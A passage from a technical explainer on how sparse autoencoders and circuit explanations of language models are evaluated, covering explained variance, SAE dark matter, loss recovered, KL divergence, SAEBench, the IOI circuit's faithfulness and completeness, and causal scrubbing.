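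In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that trained SAEs do learn such blends. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned blends and had a mean squared error of 2.73, whereas an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 also produced blends, though many features were still correct.

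Nobody knows the true L0 of a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by training SAEs at many L0 values and measuring how strongly the SAEs' feature directions overlap with ordinary activations. Most features should be irrelevant to any given token, so large overlaps suggest blending. For layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, they estimated an L0 of 200 to 250, close to the value at which a few features were best at detecting known concepts. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because the overlap measure does not always have a clear minimum and they tested only a few layers. A single L0 may also be too low for some features and too high for others.

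An SAE with the right L0 can still learn the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. They mainly missed the rare features, which contribute little to an average error.

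Korznikov and colleagues also measured how much variance an SAE can explain without learning its directions. On Gemma-2-2B, a normally trained SAE explained 85% of the variance at an L0 of 160. When they fixed the dictionary's directions at random and trained only the rest, the SAE still explained 58%. A third version, whose directions were trained but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, explained 79%. They treat this as evidence that near-random features can score well. However, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, so the 58% result is a better measure of what random directions can achieve.

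The table gives some scores from 2026 with a comparison for each. AlphaEarth and Tessera are the two sets of Earth-observation vectors.

| Activations | L0 | Explained variance | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | 64 | 99.96% | 67% outside the dominant direction | Delisle and Tan |
| GPT-2, middle layer | 64 | 99.6% | About 86% outside the dominant direction | Delisle and Tan |
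| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 160 | 85% | 58% with fixed random directions | Korznikov and colleagues |
| AlphaEarth | 16 | 97.3% | 78% with fixed random directions | *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Tessera | 16 | 91.6% | 53% with fixed random directions | *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* |

The SAE with the highest score in the table leaves a third of the non-dominant variance unexplained, so ranking the rows by explained variance would be a mistake.

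### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

Larger dictionaries leave smaller residuals, but the error seems to level off above zero. Researchers call the unexplained remainder dark matter, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that papers use this name for several different quantities. The most detailed study is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025). They tested whether a linear regression could predict the residuals of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original activation x.

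Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest. The regressions predicted 70–95% of the variance in the residual's squared length and 15–72% of the variance in the residual vector itself. The percentage for the vector was lower for larger dictionaries and higher L0s.

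Shrinkage alone does not explain the predicted residual. The SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, and a uniformly shrunken copy of x leaves a residual proportional to x. If that were the only cause, the predicted residual would have a cosine similarity of 1 with x, but the measured value was only about 0.5.

The regression divides each residual into a linear part, which it predicts from x, and a nonlinear part, which it misses. For SAEs with an L0 near 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the total FVU with the curve 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317), where W is the number of features in the dictionary. The nonlinear part stayed close to 0.122 at every size. The fits give this breakdown, in per cent of the activations' variance:

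| Part of the residual | 16,000 features | 1 million features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shrinking as the dictionary grows | 12.5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Linear, persisting | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Nonlinear | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Total FVU | 31.1 | 22.0 | 18.6 |

Engels and colleagues interpret the first row as features that the smaller SAEs have not yet learned. Larger SAEs mostly made their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. On individual tokens, too, the linear part of the error shrank as SAE size increased, while the nonlinear part barely changed.

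The last column is an extrapolation from dictionaries of up to about a million features. At some other layers, the nonlinear part also declined somewhat as dictionaries grew, and it was smaller at higher L0s.

Some of the error might come from choosing the wrong features rather than from having a poor dictionary. An SAE's encoder selects the active features in one pass. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds up a selection for each activation using the same number of features. This inference-time optimisation reduced the total FVU by 3–5%. The limit fitted for an unlimited number of features fell from 18.6% to 13.6%, but the nonlinear part fell only from 12.2% to 11.7%. Because the limit depends on the encoder, 18.6% is not a fixed property of the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*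 likewise treats the origin of this limit as unresolved.

SAE reconstructions from the preceding attention block, MLP block and residual stream removed slightly more of the nonlinear error, each predicting between 4% and 14% of it.

### Whether the nonlinear part contains missing features

The makeup of the nonlinear part matters because a larger dictionary can eventually learn a missing feature, but may never capture something that is not a sparse sum of directions. Engels and colleagues infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features still to be learned than the linear part. They suspect that the SAE itself introduces much of the nonlinear part.

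One of their arguments uses the squared length of a vector. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are active. The possible activations are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), with squared lengths of 0, 9, 16 and 25. In each case, the squared length equals 3 times the first coordinate plus 4 times the second. The squared length of a sum of nearly perpendicular features should therefore be easy to predict linearly from the vector. Across 329 SAEs, this prediction worked notably less well for the nonlinear part than for the linear part.

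The test is suggestive, but it also depends on the features having steady strengths. If a feature can have strength 0, 1 or 3, its squared lengths are 0, 1 and 9, which do not increase linearly with strength. Low predictability could therefore mean that the missing features vary in strength.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the residual from one 16,000-feature dictionary. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These differences are in the predicted direction but small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part still explained 41% of the variance, so this experiment does not rule out missing features in that part.

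The split also has a more basic problem, which is that linear regression cannot isolate all the missing features when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose activations in a plane are equally often (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each nonzero vector is a separate feature. A dictionary has the first two features and can use only one at a time. It reproduces (0.6, 0.8) as (0, 0.8), leaving an error of (0.6, 0), and reproduces the other activations exactly. The best linear prediction from the activation explains only 38% of this error's variance. The split would label the remaining 62% nonlinear, even though a single missing feature caused all of it.

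Engels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tested the split on artificial data. In the first test, they used an SAE's reconstructions as activations, so that they knew every feature, then removed some features and added noise. Their estimates closely tracked the noise, with correlations of 0.98 for noise in the activations and 0.90 for noise in the reconstructions. The second test used sums of random directions, with 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions. It failed because, even without noise, the estimated nonlinear part changed as they removed features, when it should have stayed constant. They argue, plausibly, that random directions are a poor model of real activations, but the failure shows that the split is reliable only if a network's features are suitably arranged.

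Other research gives the inference some support. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The specialised SAEs left smaller residuals, and less of what remained was linearly predictable. One would expect this if learning more of a domain's features mainly removes linear error.

The dictionaries used for the breakdown had an L0 of about 60. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of 200 to 250 is for a smaller Gemma model, but if 60 is also too low for Gemma 2 9B, some of the persistent error may come from blended features and would shrink at a higher L0. The evidence therefore favours the view that missing features are more concentrated in the linear part, but the nonlinear part may contain some too. Both parts affect the network's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to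 the reconstruction, the network's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

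## Measuring what reconstruction error does to the model's output

Explained variance doesn't measure how much later layers depend on what an SAE leaves out, so researchers also replace the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the network's predictions change.

### Loss recovered

The measurement takes three runs on the same held-out text.

1. Run the network normally and record its average cross-entropy loss (the original loss).
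2. Run it again with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in at one site, on every token, and record the spliced loss. The site can be the residual stream at some layer or the output of a single attention or MLP block.
3. Run it a third time with zeros, or the average activation, at that site and record the ablated loss.

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

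Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats per token and the spliced loss is 3.2. The score then depends on what counts as 0%.

| What counts as 0% | Loss at 0% | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros at the site | 11.0 | 7.8 / 8.0 | 97.5% |
| The mean activation at the site | 5.0 | 1.8 / 2.0 | 90% |
| Twice the original loss | 6.0 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 93.3% |

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, uses the version in the last row, which needs no ablation. In every row, the damage is a 0.2-nat rise in loss, which means the network typically gives the actual next token a probability 18% lower than before.

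Bricken and colleagues used zero ablation for their figure of 79%, and many later researchers copied them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues also used it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, although they consider it too poor a baseline. An SAE with no active features outputs the same vector for every token, so its output carries no information about the input. If that vector is the mean activation, the spliced loss in the example is 5.0, and the SAE recovers 75% of the loss when measured against zero ablation but 0% when measured against mean ablation.

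Scores from different sites are not comparable either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses for Google's Gemma-7B with various sites set to zero. The unmodified model's loss was 2.54. The table shows what an SAE at layer 20 would score if splicing it in raised the loss by 0.03 nats.

| Site | Loss with zeros at the site | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.8% |
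| MLP output | 2.69 | 79% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 0% |

Zeroing one block's output removes a single term from the residual stream, whereas zeroing the residual stream removes everything the network has computed so far. The resulting loss can be higher than that of uniform guessing. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability would produce a loss of ln 256,000 ≈ 12.5 nats. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 produces a loss of 30.4 nats. Measured against that baseline, a splice that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still recover 64% of the loss.

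For these reasons, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw increase in loss, which can be compared across sites in the same model. The choice of baseline does not change how SAEs rank at a single site, because it only stretches and shifts the scale.

Some of the researchers' scores for attention outputs at layer 27 exceeded 100%. They traced this to a difference between their text and Gemma's training data. Because of that difference, replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss. Such a score is a sign of error in the explanation.

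Loss can also stay the same while the predictions change. Suppose the network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the spliced network gives them 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and the first token comes next. The loss is 0.69 nats in both cases, so loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.26 nats. KL divergence is therefore the better test of whether the splice has preserved the network's behaviour. Both measures are averages, so they can hide large errors on rare inputs.

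### Converting a loss increase into training compute

A loss increase in nats is hard to interpret on its own. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) convert it into the training compute a language model would need to reach the spliced loss. The conversion requires a curve of loss against compute, fitted to similar models of different sizes.

Suppose the fitted curve for the model in the example is

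loss = 1.7 + 1.3 × C^(−0.1)

where C is compute as a fraction of what the original model used. At C = 1 the loss is 3.0. It reaches 3.2 at C ≈ 0.24, so splicing in the SAE does as much damage as taking away three quarters of the training compute. The answer is sensitive to the fit, however. If the exponent were −0.05, the same 0.2 nats would correspond to C ≈ 0.06.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the measure to a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale.

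Leo Gao had already suggested the measure in April 2024, in the comments on a forum post by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss under zero ablation, even though it explains only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post with Arthur Conmy and others, agreed that zero ablation was "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, but doubted that anyone could easily fit the curves precisely enough. Conmy objected that the measure takes a lot of compute, because it requires data from smaller models, and that it doesn't transfer between sites. Gao replied that the smaller models need little compute compared with the large one and often exist already. He added that any reconstruction measure will differ between sites because the sites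 hold different information. Conmy later withdrew his point about transfer, since one could rescale compute the way loss recovered rescales loss.

Nanda's objection is the most serious of these, as the gap between 24% and 6% in the example shows. But even an uncertain compute figure is more informative than the 98.2% figure, which makes a large drop in performance look negligible.

Neither number shows which abilities the splice has damaged. A spliced GPT-4 may fail at different things from a smaller model with the same average loss. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* considers several reasons why models perform poorly when run on reconstructions, and a drop in performance is compatible with all of them. The SAEs may be badly trained or have too few active features per token, part of the signal may be too dense for a sparse dictionary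 to learn, or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong.

### Why small errors can do large damage

For a small error δ in an activation, the change in loss is roughly

change in loss ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Suppose g = (0.01, 1). An error of (3, 0) has a squared length of 9 and raises the loss by 0.03. An error of (0, 0.3) has a squared length of only 0.09 but raises the loss by 0.3, ten times as much. An SAE that minimises squared error would correct the first error and leave the second.

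KL divergence is at its minimum when there is no error, so for small errors it grows with the square of the error's length. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small increasingly far in a chosen direction. The KL divergence typically stayed nearly flat at first, then rose roughly linearly. An error within this flat range changes the output little, but a somewhat longer one in the same direction can change it much more.

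The research log describes an SAE that reconstructed activations well but made the model's predictions much worse. At a middle layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, an SAE with 8 active features per token explained 96.1% of the variance, but splicing it in raised the loss by 76.5%. In the smaller Pythia-70M, the corresponding figures were 80.7% and 66%. Total variance per token was 18 times larger in Pythia-410M, so its SAE could leave almost four times as much squared error and still explain a larger share of the variance.

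These numbers are weak evidence about model size. The log has one training run per setting, its confidence intervals overlap, and each SAE saw only 10 million tokens. When the SAEs had 32 active features and ten times as much training data, splicing them in raised loss less in the larger model (8%) than in the smaller one (10%). The follow-up on Pythia-70M is better evidence about the measures themselves. Extending the training of its 8-feature SAE to 50 million tokens raised explained variance only from 80.7% to 86.3%, but halved the loss increase from 66% to 33%.

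Reconstruction error is a better guide to the effect on the model's output when researchers change only the dictionary's size. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence and the increase in loss both closely followed a power law in reconstruction error when L0 was fixed. The relationship changed with the SAE's design, and TopK SAEs increased GPT-2's loss less than other designs with the same reconstruction error.

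### Comparing SAE errors with random ones

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can change a model's output more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, which suggests that SAE errors are not like random noise. Wes Gurnee found this in 2024 with SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation x with its reconstruction, then with a random vector at the same distance from x, and compared the effects on next-token probabilities over 2 million tokens. The average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

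Gurnee ruled out shrinkage as the cause of the excess, because shortening x by as much as the SAE did, without changing its direction, had almost no effect. Gurnee also ruled out errors building up over the many tokens in a text, because replacing the activation at a single token still left a ratio of more than 2 for that token's prediction. The excess varied widely, with many reconstructions about as harmful as a typical random vector and others much worse.

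He called the errors pathological but acknowledged that random directions might be an unfair comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, and the other 500 have no effect on later layers. On average, half of a random error's squared length lies in the unused dimensions. If KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of the error within the used dimensions, a random error raises it half as much as an SAE error of the same length that lies entirely in those dimensions. The ratio would then be 2 even if the SAE's errors were otherwise random.

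GPT-2's activations favour some directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that pairs of activations have an average cosine similarity of about 0.42 after subtracting the SAE's constant vector. For random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the average would be close to zero.

Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's experiment with baselines that account for these sensitivities. One baseline draws two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moves x in the direction of their difference. The other uses the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. Heimersheim had previously moved x towards another activation, but that direction includes −x, so the move also removes what the network had stored at that token. Leaving x out of the direction made the perturbations less harmful and the comparison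 fairer.

The reconstructions still did much more damage than random vectors without any preferred direction, which confirms Gurnee's measurement. Their KL divergence was generally similar to that of the new baselines, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match was worse at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Both experiments used GPT-2 small and relied mainly on averages.

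SAE errors can still do damage even though they look normal after the correction. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of features, some with a negative sign. An error that does as much damage as such a difference could easily consist of features the SAE missed or added by mistake. It would be wrong to dismiss this error as noise, especially since Engels and colleagues could predict part of SAE "dark matter" from the activations.

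### Training dictionaries on the network's output

Since splicing reveals errors that squared distance misses, one can train the SAE to reduce the effect of splicing. Braun, Taylor and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). On each training step, they ran the rest of the network on the reconstruction and adjusted the SAE to reduce the KL divergence between the spliced and original predictions. They kept the usual penalty on active features and left the network's weights unchanged.

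At layer 6, an end-to-end SAE increased the loss less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE with the same L0, for L0 between 50 and 300. Doubling the ordinary SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

An end-to-end SAE isn't trained directly to reproduce the activations, so an inaccurate reconstruction can still produce the right output. Suppose later layers use only the sum of two coordinates, and the network always stores its information in the first. A reconstruction that turns (4, 0) into (0, 4) leaves the output unchanged, even though its squared error of 32 is twice the squared length of the activation. An explanation based on this reconstruction would wrongly place the information in the second coordinate.

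Braun and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their end-to-end SAEs, which left much larger errors in the activations of every later layer than ordinary SAEs did, despite similar output probabilities. They therefore trained a third type that was also trained to match the original activations at all later layers. The table compares one SAE of each type, chosen because they increased the loss by similar amounts.

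| Training target | L0 | Features in use | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output probabilities | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output probabilities and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third type was about as accurate as the ordinary SAE in the last layers and needed roughly half as many active features per token. It reconstructed layer 6 less well, which is reasonable if the parts it misses have no effect later in the network. It is the safest of the three for explaining how the network works, because it has to match both the output and the activations in the layers leading to it.

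Lee and Heimersheim's tests make the other end-to-end results look less reliable. They extended the error vectors of Braun and colleagues' SAEs beyond their normal length. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence stayed close to the covariance-matched baseline. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, it stayed low at first, then rose sharply from a length of about 50 (the average distance between two activations at that layer is 82). The training seems to have placed large errors where they have little effect on the network's output, but only up to a certain length.

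They also pushed activations along the directions of individual features. End-to-end features changed the output no more than ordinary ones did, although one would expect features chosen for their effect on the output to change it more. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end features spread more evenly over all directions, including ones the network is insensitive to. They caution that comparing SAEs with equal L0 may not be fair.

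Braun and colleagues discuss whether training on a measure makes it less trustworthy, and reply that researchers should want explanations that account for more of the network's performance. This justifies training on KL divergence, but it also makes a low KL divergence weaker evidence of a good explanation than it would be for an ordinary SAE. Errors at later layers are a more independent check, unless training also targeted them.

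### Fidelity and other tests in SAEBench

A dictionary that preserves the output may still divide it into unhelpful pieces. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on fidelity, measured as loss recovered with zero ablation, and on a range of other tests. Five of the other tests check whether features correspond to separate concepts.

| Test | What a good SAE provides |
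|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A single feature that identifies a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | A "starts with S" feature that is active on every word starting with S |
| RAVEL | Features that can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Spurious correlation removal | Features whose removal stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
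| Targeted probe perturbation | Features whose removal affects the detection of one class and not the others |

The results conflicted most clearly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that a small set of general features has to work without the more specific ones. Among SAEs with 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, at the usual L0 values of about 40 to 200, they were best or nearly best on all five tests in the table. But they were worse on loss recovered than TopK SAEs and the closely related BatchTopK SAEs.

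Feature absorption helps explain the conflict. If an SAE has a feature for the word "short" and another for "starts with S", both should be active on "short". The SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower, so the SAE looks better on a plot of fidelity against sparsity. But anyone relying on the "starts with S" feature will find that it misses some words for no apparent reason.

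An SAE's fidelity does not determine how well it does on other tests. SAEs with the original ReLU design scored worst on loss recovered, yet the widest of them were the best at sparse probing with one feature once L0 exceeded 200. Several newer designs that improved reconstruction were hard to tell apart on the other tests. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good fidelity for a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient.

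The other tests also have weaknesses. ReLU SAEs appeared to suffer less from absorption in the beta version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in December 2024, but better-trained ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the many features that were never active. They also tried SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, which has learned nothing. These SAEs generally scored much lower than SAEs for the trained model, but not on targeted probe perturbation. A good score on that test alone is therefore little evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. All five tests also depend on concepts that people already have labels for, so they can't measure how well an SAE captures unfamiliar ones.

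Later work also tests whether separate training runs learn the same features, which fidelity scores can miss. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), SAEs for a small transformer trained on arithmetic stopped improving their reconstruction by epoch 20, but the dictionaries from different runs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that reconstruction can appear to have converged while two runs' feature directions are within 1.5% of the similarity expected by chance. If researchers stop training when reconstruction error levels off, another run with an equally good score might produce different features.

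### Splicing many layers at once

The scores above all come from splicing one site at a time, but an explanation of a whole network has to cover every layer. Suppose a network has 12 layers and each splice alone raises the loss by 0.2 nats, as in the first example, which scored 97.5% with zero ablation. If the increases add, splicing all 12 layers raises the loss from 3.0 to 5.4. That is worse than the 5.0 that resulted from replacing one site's activation with its mean.

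The effects of separate splices may not simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 splices puts an error of length 1 into the residual stream, later layers pass it on unchanged, and KL divergence grows with the square of the combined error's length. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their combined length is √12 ≈ 3.5, and the KL divergence is 12 times that of a single splice. If they all point in the same direction, their combined length is 12, and the KL divergence is 144 times that of a single splice, as long as the error is still small enough for the square relationship to hold. If each layer also enlarges the errors it receives by 10%, the combined length in the second case rises from 12 to about 21. Every SAE after the first also receives activations that earlier splices have altered, which may make it activate the wrong features.

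Errors can also overlap, which limits their combined effect. If SAEs at two neighbouring layers both drop the same feature from the residual stream, the second has nothing left to remove, so using both degrades the model's output no more than using the first alone.

The strongest pattern Gurnee found was that the tokens whose reconstructions did unusually large damage at one layer tended to be the same at other layers. This could mean either that errors reinforce one another or that several SAEs are missing the same information, so researchers can't work out the total damage from single-layer scores and have to measure it with all the reconstructions spliced in at once. When they trace circuits through several layers of features, they often avoid the build-up of errors by adding each residual back as an error node, which keeps the network's output exact but leaves part of the computation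 unexplained.

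## Testing whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour

A circuit only has to explain one behaviour on one kind of prompt, so it covers less than a set of dictionaries for every layer. Researchers test it by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. A circuit can do well on this test even if it is missing parts, and the result depends on how the researchers disable the rest.

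### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They found a circuit that uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

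The performance measure is the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score a network gives a token before converting all the scores to probabilities. F(M) is the average logit difference for the full model M, and F(C) is the average when only the heads in circuit C work normally. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with a set of components K removed. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

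| Criterion | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)\| is small for every subset K of the circuit |
| Minimality | For every component v in the circuit, some set K of the others makes \|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))\| large |

To see why faithfulness is not enough, suppose a network has two separate paths, A and B, and either one can produce the right name by itself. F is 4 if at least one path works and 0 if neither does.

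| Removed | Full network | Circuit containing only A | Circuit containing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Path A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both paths | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but the first is incomplete, because removing A destroys the circuit's performance and leaves the network's intact. Someone who relied on the first circuit to switch off the behaviour would disable A, which would change nothing. The larger circuit is also minimal, even though removing A alone has no effect, because removing A after B lowers the score from 4 to 0. This is why the minimality criterion allows the tester to remove other components first.

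GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the model robust to such losses.

### Where the IOI circuit fell short

The full model's logit difference was 3.56, meaning it rated the right name about 35 times as probable as the other one. The circuit's logit difference differed from this by 0.46, or 13%, so Wang and colleagues credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the original value.

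Completeness is much harder to test, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit and the model responded similarly. They then built subsets by repeatedly adding the head that most increased the disagreement between the two. With some of these subsets removed, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

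A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged by faithfulness alone, it was the better circuit. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, whereas the larger circuit failed only under the targeted search.

The 87% also covers only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place when measuring it. The model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit relies on a large amount of computation that it does not explain.

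Better evidence for the circuit comes from a prediction about new prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong one more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated the other name, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

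*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines two kinds of test to look for backup paths without searching through subsets. Noising disrupts a component during a normal run, while denoising restores its normal value during a run on a corrupted prompt. The results depend on how two paths combine.

| Combination | Noising one path | Denoising one path |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either path is enough | Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns |
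| AND: both paths are necessary | Behaviour fails | Behaviour stays absent |
| ADDER: each path contributes a share | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour partly returns |

A search that uses only noising may discard one path of an OR gate, and a search that uses only denoising may discard both paths of an AND gate. Using both tests avoids these mistakes, but testing components one at a time can still miss nested gates. Suppose the behaviour occurs if A and B both work, or if C and D both work. A looks irrelevant in both tests because noising it has no effect while C and D still work, and denoising it has no effect while B is still corrupted.

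### Causal scrubbing

A circuit usually comes with an interpretation of what each part computes, which may be wrong even if the circuit is faithful. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the interpretation as well. The test replaces every activation with one that should be equivalent if the interpretation is true, then measures whether performance drops.

Suppose a network flags suspicious payments. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the amount is over $1,000, component B checks whether the account is new, and the network flags the payment if either is true. The test has six steps.

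1. Draw the hypothesis as a small graph of computations and match each one to a component of the network. Every unmatched component counts as irrelevant.
2. Pick a payment from the dataset, such as $5,000 from an old account.
3. Pick another payment at random that also exceeds $1,000, and use A's activation from that payment. Do the same for B with a random payment from an old account.
4. Give the irrelevant components their activations from a payment chosen completely at random.
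5. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and record the loss for the original payment.
6. Repeat with many payments and convert the average loss to a percentage recovered, where 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs.

If the hypothesis also covers how A does its check, the same procedure applies to the components that feed into A. A hypothesis that leaves something out should score badly. For example, if A also responds to the currency, some of the swaps in step 3 will change its output. Redwood Research prefers these swaps to replacing activations with zeros or means, because swaps keep each activation within its normal range and remove only its connection to the current input.

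The first application was a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses balances. Under the basic hypothesis, three attention heads pass information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Redwood Research tested this hypothesis with added claims about how the heads do these checks. The score was 88% with details about the first two heads, 84% with details about the third, and 72% with both. A more specific hypothesis has more chances to fail because it permits more swaps, which here involved up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

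The second application was to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. For a two-layer model, the standard account of these heads recovered only 35% of the performance, which showed that it left out a lot. Redwood Research raised this to 86% with several changes to the account, including letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

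The meaning of a score of 86% is less clear. A few months later, one of the authors wrote in the comments that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but could not tell whether a lower score meant that an explanation was nearly right or useless. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Co-author Buck Shlegeris commented that the results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

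### How a false hypothesis can pass

A false hypothesis can also score highly. In tests on artificial networks with known mechanisms, causal scrubbing recognised true hypotheses but failed to reject some false ones (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*). The main cause was cancellation, in which scrubbing improves the network's performance on some inputs and worsens it on others by the same total amount.

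For example, suppose a component of a film-review classifier pushes the prediction towards "positive" if the review names the director and towards "negative" if it doesn't. In the test data, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones name the director. The loss is 1 when the push is right and 3 when it is wrong, so the average is 2. To test the hypothesis that this component is irrelevant, we replace its activation on each review with its activation on a random review. Every review now gets the right push half the time, so the average loss is still 2. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, even though the component affects every prediction.

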